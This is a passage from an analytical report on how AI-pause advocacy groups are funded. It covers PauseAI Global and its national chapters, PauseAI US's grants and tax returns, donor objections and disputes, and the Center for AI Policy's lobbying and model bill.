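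Other passages fit this reading less well. The summary at the top of the appeal calls the $600,000 PauseAI's "resources", which sounds like income. The figure may instead leave out money PauseAI Global passed on to others. It was funding PauseAI UK, for instance, but could do so only until the end of June 2026, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Someone may also have used an old total or mixed up the currencies.

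The foundation's accounts should resolve the discrepancy between the two figures. PauseAI's first bookkeeping year ran from February 2024 to the end of 2025, and it promised to publish an annual report within six months, by the end of June 2026, which was about the time of the appeal. Until the figures are reconciled, the funding page is the better guide to PauseAI's income because it names the donors and the amounts. A donor who read only the appeal would have underestimated what PauseAI had received by at least a quarter.

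Da Rui and Fournes present the low total as evidence that PauseAI is neglected and efficient. Even $830,000 over two and a half years is a small sum for a network in 15 countries, so their point holds. But most of that money arrived in the last few months of the period, and much of the early growth cost almost nothing, so PauseAI's costs in its first two years are a poor guide to what it would cost to run with a professional staff.

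### What possible donors objected to

Several people who replied to the appeal discussed whether they would give, and they had different reasons for hesitating. They are a small, unrepresentative group, but they are the kind of donors PauseAI was trying to reach.

One reader thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available but had not donated, because American and Chinese companies build the most advanced AI and PauseAI Global works in neither country. This reader guessed that convincing American policymakers was about three times as likely to lead to a treaty as convincing Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. Volunteers from PauseAI Australia answered that countries outside the rivalry can propose terms that neither the American nor the Chinese government would see as a surrender. That may be true, and it is a reason to have some campaigners in such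 countries, but it doesn't show that the next dollar should go there.

Tax law hindered another gift, from a reader who kept most of their charitable money in a donor-advised fund. The reader was interested in PauseAI but looked at PauseAI US because the American organisation is a 501(c)(3) and the Dutch one is not.

PauseAI Global also had trouble because it shared a name with PauseAI US, a legally separate group with its own leaders. One commenter, Dave Kasten, objected to the way the PauseAI US director attacked other people in the field on social media. Kasten would not give to PauseAI Global either while it kept the same name and did not explain how closely the two groups had been linked at the start. By September 2026 PauseAI had publicly broken with PauseAI US (*PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*). This may have reassured some donors, though people outside the field will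 probably keep confusing the two.

A fourth objection was about the message. The reader who had been on the London march was thinking of donating, but had noticed that PauseAI's speaker there never mentioned the risk of human extinction. PauseAI's official positions do mention it, but its second international campaign focused on jobs, to reach people who had not thought about larger dangers. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI.

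PauseAI Global needs ordinary voters as members, and many of them worry about work or data centres. Its donors so far have mostly come from a small community that worries about extinction. A campaign that appeals to voters can put off these donors, and members do not give enough to replace the lost donations.

Other readers doubted that public pressure matters as much as PauseAI believes. A member of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, noted that the American government had banned Fable, one of Anthropic's models, without any visible public campaign. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without pressure from voters, but argued that a lasting international pause would require it. He said such a pause would need years of commitment against the interests of a powerful industry, and that one leader can easily reverse what another did alone.

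The same CeSIA member thought PauseAI was well worth funding and that its end would be a loss. But the member wondered why it had attracted so much less support than FLI for a similar public statement, and suggested that its reputation was low. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* and the comments around it, Fournes instead blamed a lack of reach, noting that FLI spent $17 million in 2024 and that ControlAI, another campaign group, had about ten times PauseAI's budget. He accepted that some well-known scientists keep their distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position. Both explanations are plausible, and they reinforce each other, because a group with few prominent supporters finds it harder to raise the money that would extend its reach.

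### From October to December 2026

Soon after the appeal appeared, a volunteer asked what would happen to the chapters if the money ran out. Fournes replied that PauseAI had just heard of a large donation that should keep it going for two more months, until about December. If the money still ran short, PauseAI would go back to being run by volunteers. Fournes did not name the donor or the amount. Two months would cost $50,000 at the survival rate of $25,000 a month, and more than twice that at the rate PauseAI may actually have been spending.

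Unlike a lobbying office such as CAIP, PauseAI has volunteers to fall back on, because most of its people are unpaid and some chapters have little need of the central organisation. PauseAI Australia did not rely on the international organisation's money, and one of the chapter's directors said its volunteers would carry on if the international organisation stopped for a time. Losing the paid team would still hurt, since it trains new organisers and coordinates campaigns across countries. The team was also bringing the chapters' web domains and social media accounts under central control, which would make a sudden collapse more disruptive for the chapters as that work progressed.

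By late September there had been a burst of public interest in AI safety, the kind of opportunity PauseAI had asked for $1 million to prepare for. PauseAI was still active, but it had a small team and perhaps three months of funding. Fournes described it as "capacity constrained" and in need of volunteers, and urged people in the field to drop everything for a few days and contact journalists and politicians.

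It is unclear how PauseAI Global covered its costs in the following months. If the promised donation arrived, the group made it past its first deadline, but by its own figures it would have needed more money by about December. Even if it applied successfully to SFF's slow 2026 round, the grant might have arrived only as its money was running out.

The wider funding shortage continued. On 25 November, Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, and that more money would be useful within weeks rather than months. Vael Gates had founded a grassroots group, Humans in Control, and so knew the problem first-hand, though most of the groups in the post had written their own descriptions and had an interest in attracting donors. Gates also warned that a group short of money can become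 too cautious to act when a chance comes. Under its fallback plan, PauseAI would keep its name and volunteers but lose the organisers it had hired with FLI's grant.

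## PauseAI UK and PauseAI France: national chapters raising their own money

PauseAI Global's shortage of money also affected PauseAI UK, because PauseAI Global had always paid all of the British chapter's costs. That support was due to end on 30 June 2026, after which PauseAI UK would have to raise about £100,000 a year itself. The change was partly deliberate, as PauseAI was becoming a federation whose national chapters raise their own funds. The French chapter already had staff on its own payroll.

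### How the federation divides the money

In March 2026 PauseAI Global (2026) issued a charter that distinguishes local groups from chapters. A local group is an informal gathering in a city or country, while a chapter has a core team and has shown that it can run sustained campaigns. In return, chapters get more support from PauseAI Global. They use the PauseAI name under a licence that PauseAI Global can revoke, and they must accept its core values, public positions and code of conduct, but they decide almost everything else themselves.

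PauseAI UK used to be a division of PauseAI Global and did not ask for its own donations. Its director, Joseph Miller, writes in *One year of PauseAI UK* that under the new model, national chapters are separate legal entities that raise money independently, and PauseAI Global gives new chapters some starting funds. PauseAI's guide for new chapters, however, requires only a signed agreement with the central organisation and treats a legal entity as optional. A group of volunteers can operate without one for a long time but will probably need one before it can hire anybody.

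Chapters can still apply to PauseAI Global for microgrants, although PauseAI encourages them to raise their own money too. According to PauseAI's description of its structure, PauseAI Global also pays the directors of chapters it considers strategically important, while other chapter leads are volunteers or work for their own chapter. In March 2026, volunteers ran every national group except those in France, the UK and the US, and the US group was independent.

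The guide makes each national lead responsible for fundraising, along with strategy and reporting. Each month a chapter should collect at least 20 signatures and recruit 5 to 20 people, depending on its size, and each quarter it should hold a protest. The guide sets no target for fundraising.

PauseAI Global may close, and a chapter with its own bank account can continue without it. But such a chapter also needs its own board and accounts, and it may compete with PauseAI Global for the same donors. In the summer of 2026, PauseAI Global and PauseAI UK appealed for money on the same forum at about the same time. Matilda da Rui, who co-wrote PauseAI Global's appeal, was also deputy director of PauseAI UK.

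### PauseAI UK's first appeal

By early July 2026, individual donors and members had given PauseAI UK about £13,000 in two months, according to its crowdfunding appeal on Manifund. The group had enough money left for about three months at its minimal level of spending, and was using the appeal to raise money for salaries and other core costs.

- Gifts: £13,000 ÷ 2 = £6,500 a month
- Costs: £100,000 ÷ 12 = about £8,300 a month
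- Shortfall: about £1,800 a month, or £22,000 a year

PauseAI UK covered 78% of its costs, a good start for a group that had never raised its own money. How long it could last depended mostly on whether people kept giving. If it had £25,000 in the bank, enough for three months of its usual costs, gifts of £6,500 a month would keep it going for more than a year. If gifts fell by half, the money would last about five months. PauseAI UK may have had less than £25,000, since it based its three-month figure on minimal spending.

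Gifts will probably fall. The first people to answer an appeal are usually an organisation's closest supporters, and many of them give once. About £5,000 came in soon after Miller published his review of the year, which he can't repeat every month. The group is also small. In June Miller counted about 20 volunteers who worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. Even if these were 120 different people, each would have to give more than £800 a year to cover the budget.

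PauseAI Global had already found it hard to raise money this way, even with a much larger network to ask. In January 2026, its Christmas appeal for volunteer stipends stood at €10,608 from 46 donations, about half its target.

PauseAI UK's appeal was harder because the group cannot claim Gift Aid, which adds 25p to each pound a British taxpayer gives to charity. The group does political work, so it is not a registered charity. If all its donors had been British taxpayers, Gift Aid would have raised £6,500 a month to £8,125, almost what the group needed.

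Donors on Manifund pledge money that goes to a project only if it reaches its minimum and Manifund approves it. Otherwise, they get their money back. It is unclear how much PauseAI UK raised there, or whether it could still pay its staff at the end of 2026. Its three months of funding ran out in early October, so by then it must have found more money or cut its spending. PauseAI Global could not bail it out because it had almost run out of money itself.

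### What the money bought

When Miller began spending most of his time on PauseAI UK in mid-2025, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. That August, the group published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. More than 60 British politicians signed it. Google DeepMind had not let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, the company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Miller points to the timing, but this is weak evidence that the letter caused the change.

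PauseAI UK also helped organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025. Miller believes three MPs used its notes in their speeches, and one of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment the group had proposed to a cybersecurity bill. A film screening in Parliament attracted only two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and a few staff.

The most visible result was the London march of February 2026, which went from OpenAI's offices in King's Cross to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI UK organised it with other groups, including Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the harm AI already does. PauseAI UK estimated that 300 people came, and Pull the Plug estimated 500. Miller calls his own estimate of 300 highly uncertain, because a moving crowd is hard to count.

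The size of the march matters for fundraising because Miller tells donors that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled about every seven months, a figure he accepts is rough. He says PauseAI and Pull the Plug each brought about half of the marchers. That would put PauseAI's own turnout at around 150, though he thinks this is a bit low because many people came for both groups.

The unusually low turnout at the February 2025 protest is a better argument for paying an organiser. Miller says he was busy and put far less work into that protest. If attendance depends that much on one person's time, a salary may raise turnout more than the growth curve suggests, but the group would also shrink quickly if it could no longer pay him.

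PauseAI UK ran both PauseCon training events, in London and Brussels, on behalf of PauseAI Global. Didier Coeurnelle, a volunteer inspired by the London event, proposed and funded the one in Brussels.

Miller guesses that, with its current staff and funding, PauseAI UK has about a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms society, and that money for a staff of ten would raise the chance to about 50%. He counts volunteers as dedicated if they give five hours a month, including time at events. I don't put much weight on either estimate, because 10,000 is still around a hundred times the number of people PauseAI UK could rely on in June.

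### Donors who want to stay anonymous

PauseAI UK has published a policy on anonymous gifts. Miller wrote it because much of the money the group could get came on the condition that the donor stay anonymous. Some possible donors work for AI companies and fear retaliation from their employers. Others also support political candidates and don't want the industry to target them, or fund think tanks that don't want to be linked to protesters. Some simply value their privacy.

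Secrecy about funding is a particular problem for a group that claims to speak for the public. An AI company might pay for a campaign because it expects new rules to hurt its competitors more. An investor who has bet against AI shares might want a pause to lower their price, and one who owns them might like the publicity about AI's power. A foreign government might want Britain to restrain its own AI industry.

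PauseAI UK knows who its donors are but doesn't make their names public. It considered keeping donors anonymous even to itself, so that none could influence it, but decided against it because outsiders couldn't check that it really didn't know, and because it has to avoid taking money from people under sanctions.

Anyone who gives PauseAI UK more than £1,000 must provide a name, an email address and a country of residence, and the group checks whether the person is under sanctions, politically exposed or notorious. It is mainly concerned with gifts above £10,000, but without the lower threshold a donor could avoid the checks by splitting a large gift into small ones. Donors who give more than £10,000 must also explain where the money came from and say whether they are acting for anyone else or have major financial interests in AI, not counting index funds.

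PauseAI UK does not usually rule out donors for owning shares in an AI company. But a shareholding could give a donor a reason to steer the campaign, for example towards Anthropic and away from OpenAI. PauseAI UK therefore accepts gifts from such donors only without conditions, and would return the money if the donor tried to influence its strategy. It applies the same checks to people who advise rich donors on grants, since an adviser can have as much influence as the donor.

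The board decides whether to accept the money. Its members are Miller, Joep Meindertsma (who founded PauseAI), the futurist David Wood and Jonathan Bostock, who does AI alignment research. All are long-standing members of PauseAI, and only Miller has ever been paid to work for it.

Miller would prefer to publish every donation, but says that "beggars can't be choosers". He thinks secret donors make a pause look like a fringe idea, when PauseAI UK wants people to see it as common sense. He also says that because there are few possible donors, the group has to keep quiet about who has turned it down, or outsiders could work out who had donated by elimination. This makes it harder to get advice, since fundraising advisers first want to know whom the group has already asked.

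The board is a reasonable safeguard against a donor with a hidden motive, but a weaker one against the group's need for money swaying its decisions, because all four members want PauseAI UK to survive and one draws a salary from it. Outsiders also can't tell how much the group depends on its largest donor, although they can for PauseAI Global. PauseAI UK could largely fix this by publishing the size of each large gift without naming the donor.

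### Members' dues in France

Pause IA, the French chapter, is a non-profit association based in Paris, according to *Pause IA*, makesense's listing on a French jobs site. In its 2026 appeal, PauseAI Global called Pause IA the federation's "first self-sustaining chapter", with more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll. The French chapter had started ten local groups since December 2025.

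Dues are a steadier source of income than an appeal because members expect to pay again, and losing one of a hundred members hardly matters. But the appeal gives neither the size of the dues nor the cost of the payroll, so whether one covers the other is unclear. A full-time job at the French minimum wage costs about €22,000 a year before the employer's social contributions. A hundred members would bring in:

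- €2,000 a year if each paid €20 a year
- €12,000 if each paid €10 a month
- €24,000 if each paid €20 a month

Dues could therefore pay for one low-paid employee only if members gave close to €20 a month, which is a lot for an association. If its dues are lower, Pause IA must also rely on other donations.

The description "self-sustaining" may leave out some help from PauseAI Global. The posts PauseAI Global advertised with the FLI grant included head of the French chapter. If it was paying for that post in 2026, the French chapter was paying its other staff but not its leader. Fournes's two years of unpaid work also helped to build the chapter. Paying for that work at British rates might have cost a large part of PauseAI UK's annual budget.

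The German chapter has gone further without paid staff. Volunteers still ran it in March 2026, one of them working full-time to set up local groups. It has briefed more than 40 members of the German parliament on the risk of extinction from AI, and 152 professors signed its statement calling for limits on AI. This is impressive for a chapter that costs so little, but the chapter relies on people who can afford to work without pay.

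## PauseAI US: from individual gifts to institutional grants

Unlike the German volunteers, PauseAI US founder Holly Elmore wanted to hire employees to direct its volunteers, so the group needed money for salaries almost from the start. It raises funds separately from PauseAI Global.

### From one organiser to three employees

Elmore trained as an evolutionary biologist and spent years organising for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and includes many AI safety donors. In 2023, while working at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, she began campaigning for an AI pause. She first asked the public for $10,000 to pay for her time, travel and events. The GoFundMe page *Organizing to pause the development of AI* shows $7,356 from 33 donors, an average of about $220.

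Larger gifts allowed Elmore to quit her job. She wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they ranged from about $400 to $10,000 and came from donors linked to Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity. The donors could not deduct these gifts from their taxes because the money went to a person, not a charity. Lightspeed Grants also gave her an individual grant.

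In 2024 Elmore set up PauseAI US and applied for charity status. While the application was pending, Manifund acted as the group's fiscal sponsor. Donors gave to Manifund's own charity and got their tax deduction, and Manifund passed the money on for a 5% fee. This also let the group seek grants from foundations. Elmore applied for 501(c)(4) status for a second body, the PauseAI US Action Fund, which would let it lobby without limit.

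PauseAI US did not need the second body yet. Its 2024 tax return, republished by Siviq, a site that compiles data on American non-profits, lists $21,752 in lobbying out of $249,095 in total costs. The group had chosen the numerical test for charities, which would have allowed it to spend about $49,800 on lobbying.

### The shortage of late 2024

PauseAI US received several speculation grants, which are quick awards that one authorised person can make before SFF's main round. Elmore expected more from the main round but received nothing. In November, PauseAI US (2024) wrote on the forum that its money would last only until the end of the year. It had just hired its third employee, an operations director.

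Because SFF treats speculation grants as advances, the recommenders may have thought the group worth funding, but not beyond what it had already received. It was also a lean year for SFF. SFF's promised feedback had not arrived by the time of the appeal, so Elmore could not tell donors why SFF had turned her down.

One reader asked her that question. The reader thought a funder's refusal could be a reason for others not to give, but that donors who rely too much on a few grantmakers would miss good opportunities. A rejected group can therefore lose other donations as well as the grant, especially if it can't explain why it was rejected.

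The appeal set out the group's costs for a year:

- Salaries: $260,000
- Operating costs, such as bookkeeping, software and insurance: about $24,000
- Events: $7,500 to $15,000
- Total: $291,500 to $299,000

Elmore asked for $150,000 to cover the first half of 2025. If the appeal failed, she would cut the group down to herself, on a salary just large enough to live on in the San Francisco Bay Area, and keep a few activities going while she looked for money. A reader suggested that shrinking for lack of money does more harm than growing does good, so a small group should grow slowly and keep enough money in reserve to last longer. Salaries made up almost nine-tenths of the budget, so PauseAI US could not save much without cutting staff.

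Another possible donor was confident that PauseAI US could run protests but doubted that its lobbying added much to the work of groups like CAIP. Felix De Simone, who led the lobbying, answered that CAIP worked mainly on American rules, while he argued for a treaty. Elmore added that her group's influence came from its grassroots supporters, whereas other lobbyists relied on prestige or money. De Simone had met with 16 congressional offices since August and planned to meet with more than 50 others within six months.

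The appeal raised $100,000, two-thirds of its target. PauseAI US's Manifund account lists twelve gifts, one of them for $90,000. The other eleven totaled $10,000, and the typical one was about $400.

The large gift was a single Bitcoin from Greg Colbourn, who also supports PauseAI Global. Manifund helped him donate the coin without paying British capital gains tax, which he said let him give about 32% more. If he had sold it and paid the tax first, PauseAI US would have received roughly $68,000. Colbourn said he intended to give PauseAI Global a similar amount, which is consistent with the total on that group's funding page a year later.

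In its closing note, PauseAI US said the $100,000 was more than a third of its 2025 funding. At about $24,600 a month, the money would pay for four months of expenses, or slightly less after Manifund takes its 5%.

### What the tax returns show

The 2024 return supports Elmore's account of the shortage. PauseAI US had an income of $288,319 that year and ended the year with $113,534 in cash. Without the money from the appeal, it would have entered 2025 with less than $20,000, which would not have covered a month of expenses.

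The return does not name the donors. Grantable's *Pauseai Us*, a profile based on the grants that American non-profits report to the IRS, lists only the $100,000 from Manifund's charity. The remaining $188,000 must have come from individuals and from funders not listed in the profile, presumably including the speculation grants. Colbourn's Bitcoin made up 31% of the year's income, so donor concentration was at least that high. It was higher if the speculation grants, which were probably all Jaan Tallinn's money, came to more than $90,000.

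The group was also weaker than its bank balance suggests:

- Cash: $113,534
- Other assets: $4,930
- Loans from officers: $64,676
- Other debts: $14,564
- Left after debts: $39,224

The loans are probably Elmore's unpaid salary. She told donors that PauseAI US owed her for work she had done before it formally existed, and that she had gone without further pay when it could not afford to pay her. She was donating part of this back to the group as part of her pledge to give away 10% of her income. If the whole $64,676 was owed to her, her loans equaled a quarter of the group's costs for the year. Repaying her at the end of December would have left the group about $49,000, enough to run for two months.

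The 2025 return, which would show how the group recovered, does not seem to be public yet. Lucidodata, another site that compiles these returns, still lists 2024 as the latest year. An American charity with an extension can file as late as the following November, and copies take time to appear online.

Near the end of 2025, Elmore put PauseAI US's annual budget at $440,000 and said this was in line with the previous year (*Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, 2025). If that was about what the group spent in 2025, it spent well over the roughly $295,000 it had planned. It started the year with $113,534, so it would have had to raise at least $326,000 more, over three times what the Manifund appeal brought in.

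### The donation election and small appeals

In the Effective Altruism Forum's yearly donation election, users vote on which organisations should share a pot of money. In 2024 the strongest rival to PauseAI US was the Animal Welfare Fund. Elmore argued that the fund would carry on whatever the result, while PauseAI US, a young political group that many charitable funders exclude, could do much more with the money.

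PauseAI US ranked very well but finished just outside the places that won money. Some people who had read the discussion still gave to it separately, and one donor increased his gift after seeing how many votes the group was getting. Elmore later said the effort had paid for itself, though she might have raised as much by other means. She did not enter in 2025, mainly because her father was dying.

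During the 2024 vote she told readers that PauseAI US had "no big funders". It had no long-term backer like Open Philanthropy, but her description overstated the case. The group had received several grants through SFF, and its income that year included $90,000 from one man.

PauseAI US gained charity status soon after the appeal. It closed its Manifund page and moved to cheaper fundraising platforms. Manifund's 5% fee would have come to $22,000 a year on a budget of $440,000. Later the group cut all ties with Manifund because it had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to her part in the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The break may make it harder for PauseAI US to get small grants quickly, since Manifund's regrantors are among the few people who can make them to a group of its kind.

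PauseAI US has raised little from its smaller appeals. One asked for $10,000 to buy two years of Muster, software that lets supporters phone their representatives from the group's website and records the calls. Previously, staff talked callers through several steps and counted the calls with an online form. The appeal's donation page shows $6,375 from nine supporters. That is few donors for a group that had founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states by 2026, although other supporters may have given through its general donation page. Like PauseAI Global, PauseAI US seems to get far more time than money from its members.

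### The grant from FLI

The largest grant to PauseAI US whose amount is public is $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), for raising public awareness and involving communities. FLI's *PauseAI US* (2026) is dated 12 May 2026 but does not give the year of the grant.

FLI probably made the $200,000 grant in 2025. Elmore named FLI and SFF among her funders late that year, about six months before FLI published the entry. FLI also supported PauseAI Global in 2025, and $200,000 would account for most of the extra money PauseAI US must have found that year. But FLI could also have made an earlier, smaller grant, in which case the $200,000 might have come in 2026. The 2025 tax return may settle the question if it shows a large enough rise in income.

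PauseAI US does not appear among the grants SFF recommended in its main 2025 round, so Elmore probably meant the 2024 speculation grants when she mentioned SFF.

FLI's $200,000 would cover about five and a half months of PauseAI US's $440,000 budget. It is less than half of what FLI gave PauseAI Global. PauseAI US had employed staff for longer, but PauseAI Global planned to add several staff positions and chapters.

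### Elmore's account of Open Philanthropy

Elmore told voters in the 2024 donation election that Open Philanthropy would not fund her "for political reasons". A year later, she said that in 2023 Open Philanthropy had given her nonsensical reasons for not exploring a pause as a policy or a campaign goal. She said she had since concluded that its staff lied to her because they served the interests of the AI company Anthropic.

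Elmore witnessed the refusal first-hand, but she inferred the motive and offered no evidence for it. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have given its own account of the conversation. A funder with "political reasons" might want to protect an AI company, fear that a protest movement would make AI safety a partisan issue, or simply prefer other policies. One commenter pointed out that a funder that refuses a group might strongly oppose it, think it falls just short of the funder's standard, or hold any view in between.

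She was also suspicious of SFF, though less so. She wrote that Tallinn lets others choose the grants because he has investments in AI companies, and that those people may favour the industry more than they realise. Another commenter doubted that his investments were the reason, and Zvi Mowshowitz gives a different reason.

Elmore disagreed with a commenter who said her group had trouble raising funds. She said the group had many funders and was probably better protected against outside control than charities that get all their money from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker.

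Some evidence supports this. PauseAI US lost its expected SFF grant in 2024 and did not change its message to win it back. Its budget also grew by about three-quarters from 2024 to late 2025. But it got through the winter of 2024 because one man gave it a Bitcoin, and FLI's grant equals 45% of a year's budget. Its funding mix is better than PauseAI Global's, but losing one donor could still force it to lay people off.

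### Did Elmore's tone cost her money?

*Thoughts on my relationship to EA* was an appeal for $1 million in 2026, which Elmore wanted partly as a reserve and partly to hire beyond her staff of three. In it, she also accused the effective altruists she was asking for money of serving the AI industry, and told them that arguing with them was no longer worth her time.

Several readers who sympathised with a pause said that this put them off. One asked Elmore to consider whether her donors had come from her angry posts or from earlier ones that explained the case for a pause. She replied that PauseAI did not need these readers and already lacked their support. Another reader thought the antagonism worked well on people who had grown tired of the movement but still cared about AI. Elmore has since cut herself off further from this group of donors. In her farewell to the forum, *Influence from within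 on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she wrote that anyone who wanted to work with PauseAI would have to do so on its terms.

A commenter noted that, despite the hostility Elmore described, her posts about AI had on average been well received and PauseAI US had done well in the donation election. Elmore answered that her opponents were a core community in the Bay Area, not the forum's ordinary readers. If she is right, her work appealed to readers with little money to give but not to the people closer to the large funders.

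### The disputes of 2026

On 10 April 2026 someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with an incendiary weapon. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that the arrest of a 20-year-old suspect had brought scrutiny to the groups campaigning against AI, including Elmore's PauseAI US. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack. The suspect had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The international organisation ran that server, and PauseAI US had a separate one. FLI still published its grant to PauseAI US a month after the attack.

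The second dispute was about Elmore herself. In September, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told supporters by email that PauseAI no longer endorsed PauseAI US's leadership. According to the passages quoted in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI objected to attacks on people's character because it thought they went against its commitment to nonviolence and were likely to drive away people the movement needed.

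Elmore had called for "Nuremberg trials" of AI company employees, including those who work on safety, and had written that "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them". Dave Kasten, the commenter who had refused to fund PauseAI Global while it shared a name with her group, accused her of harassing him. He said she had compared him to a defender of slavery over a post he meant as a joke. Another reader had also taken the post seriously.

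Many who discussed the email thought PauseAI had chosen the wrong principle. They argued that a movement has to be able to say when someone is dishonest or reckless, and that calling for a criminal trial is not a call for violence. Liron Shapira, who hosts the online show Doom Debates, thought Elmore sometimes judged people without giving enough reasons. But he valued having someone who went further than everyone else, because that made it easier for others to criticize strongly.

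According to a commenter's summary, Elmore defends her style by arguing that AI is an emergency, that people easily ignore polite criticism, and that public condemnation brings in both recruits and donations. If condemnation does bring in donations, a gentler PauseAI US might raise less money. Neither Elmore nor her critics have published figures on how many donors her attacks attract or repel.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Oliver Habryka, who both took part in the discussion, could approve SFF speculation grants in 2025. Yudkowsky said that in PauseAI Global's position he would be frantic to cut ties with PauseAI US, while Habryka defended the Nuremberg comparison. Only one such person has to approve a speculation grant, so Yudkowsky's opinion would not by itself keep PauseAI US from getting another.

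A commenter made the more serious claim that SFF had blocked money for all advocacy and for anything resembling a call for violence, supposedly including jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. The commenter also thought large funders were angry with PauseAI Global substantially because of PauseAI US. SFF has not confirmed this, and a ban on all advocacy would be inconsistent with its 2025 grants to Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, though it could have adopted the ban later. If the commenter is right, Elmore's conduct may have reduced PauseAI Global's income as well as her own group's.

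The two groups had competed for donors long before they split. When a donor asked in 2024 which of them to support, Elmore recommended PauseAI US. She said it was better run and closer to the AI companies, and she called PauseAI Global's use of volunteers as leaders "poor planning". But the groups were not fully separate at the time, as PauseAI US's 2024 tax return lists Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, as secretary of its board. One reader of the September email suggested that a funder could settle the matter by paying Elmore to start a new organisation under another name, if she gave up the PauseAI brand and became somewhat more careful about criticising people.

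No funder is known to have withdrawn a grant because of these disputes. One commenter predicted that PauseAI US might close for lack of money, because many potential donors already disliked Elmore's behaviour and it would take little more to put them off. PauseAI also said it wanted to build more with supporters in the United States, so the two groups may now compete for American volunteers. PauseAI US still has the advantage of its charity status with American donors.

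In late 2026 PauseAI US was much larger than it had been two years earlier, when it nearly ran out of money. It reported 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails from supporters. Elmore wanted to raise $1 million in 2026, enough for about 27 months at the $440,000 annual budget, but she has not said how much she raised. In November Gates counted charities as well as 501(c)(4)s among the underfunded grassroots groups. The 2026 tax return, due in 2027, will be the first to show whether income fell after PauseAI's break with Elmore.

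## The Center for AI Policy: growth in 2024 and closure in 2025

In January 2025 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had a team of ten, more than three times as many people as PauseAI US, and needed about $1.6 million a year to keep them, but by June it could not pay anyone. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, and Tristan Williams, who worked on its policy team, have written long accounts of what went wrong that only partly agree.

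### What CAIP asked Congress for

CAIP's main proposal was a model bill called the Responsible AI Act. The first version came out in April 2024. The second, published on 30 April 2025, relied more on private auditors and less on federal officials because CAIP wanted Republican support.

Under the bill, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models would have to hire private auditors. A small new federal office would check the audits and could block a model's release if it was not satisfied. The office would have special powers to recruit technical experts, whom the government normally struggles to hire. Some developers already pay outside evaluators, but often give them little time and access only to a preview version of the model. Green-Lowe argued that auditors could insist on more time and access if a company needed their work before releasing a model.

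Audits can miss dangers that only the developer knows about, so the bill also set rules on liability. If a developer, the maker of a plug-in and a user all contributed to a catastrophe, each would be liable for all the damage. The federal government could sue over major security risks, and groups of people could sue if they suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. The largest data centres would have to meet security standards and check their customers' identities, and wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. The government could also intervene immediately if an AI system was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

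CAIP did not ask for a pause. According to Green-Lowe, congressional staff who heard the idea tended to stare blankly and end the meeting, but when CAIP talked about compulsory audits, they invited it back to meet more senior people. He thought a global moratorium would probably protect people better if anyone could enact and enforce one. His bill would at least have made a later pause easier. The government had no list of the country's data centres and too few experts to decide which models counted as advanced, so he expected a moratorium ordered without preparation to take several months to affect any company.

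This was a milder pitch than the one CAIP started with. Its 2023 launch announcement said it wanted to build a "stop button for AI" in the US government, and that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years. Most of its policies had stayed the same, but the emphasis had changed. At least one grantmaker, the Long-Term Future Fund, disliked the new pitch. One of the fund's managers told Green-Lowe in April 2025 that CAIP seemed to confuse unreliable AI with AI that wipes out humanity, and might be giving up honesty for influence. Green-Lowe replied with three recent articles in which CAIP had written openly about the danger of extinction.

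### What 406 meetings achieved

In under two years CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices and 20 events, and news outlets quoted it in 46 stories. Green-Lowe also wrote that CAIP met about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. That is hard to square with the total:

- Meetings: 406 ÷ 23 months = about 18 a month, or 53 a quarter
- Offices: 535 members of Congress + about 250 committees and subcommittees = 785

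At that rate, CAIP could have met with one office in fifteen each quarter. It must have met with more once it had two full lobbyists, and many offices do little on AI, so the claim may be true of a fairly small core of staff.

The edits to draft bills are better evidence of influence than the number of meetings. Three senior members' offices accepted changes that CAIP suggested, such as strengthening a safety office or protecting the financial independence of its officials. None of the bills passed, in a session when Congress passed very little. CAIP kept the offices' names secret, as Washington custom requires, so outsiders can't check how much the text changed or whether the offices would have made the changes anyway. The edits suggest that legislative staff trusted CAIP's drafting, but they are much weaker evidence about the prospects of CAIP's own bill. Neither Green-Lowe nor Williams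 mentions a member of Congress who introduced it.

CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. CAIP also endorsed two candidates for Congress. One of them, Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their security promises, in terms that partly echoed CAIP's candidate questionnaire.

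Williams says nobody really knows whether all this made a difference. CAIP was mostly preparing for later. Green-Lowe expected Congress to act on AI only after a disaster or the growth of a mass movement, and he wanted members of Congress to have a finished bill and people they trusted when that happened. He thought the field had wasted such a chance in the spring of 2023, when Congress was briefly alarmed about AI and nobody had a bill ready.

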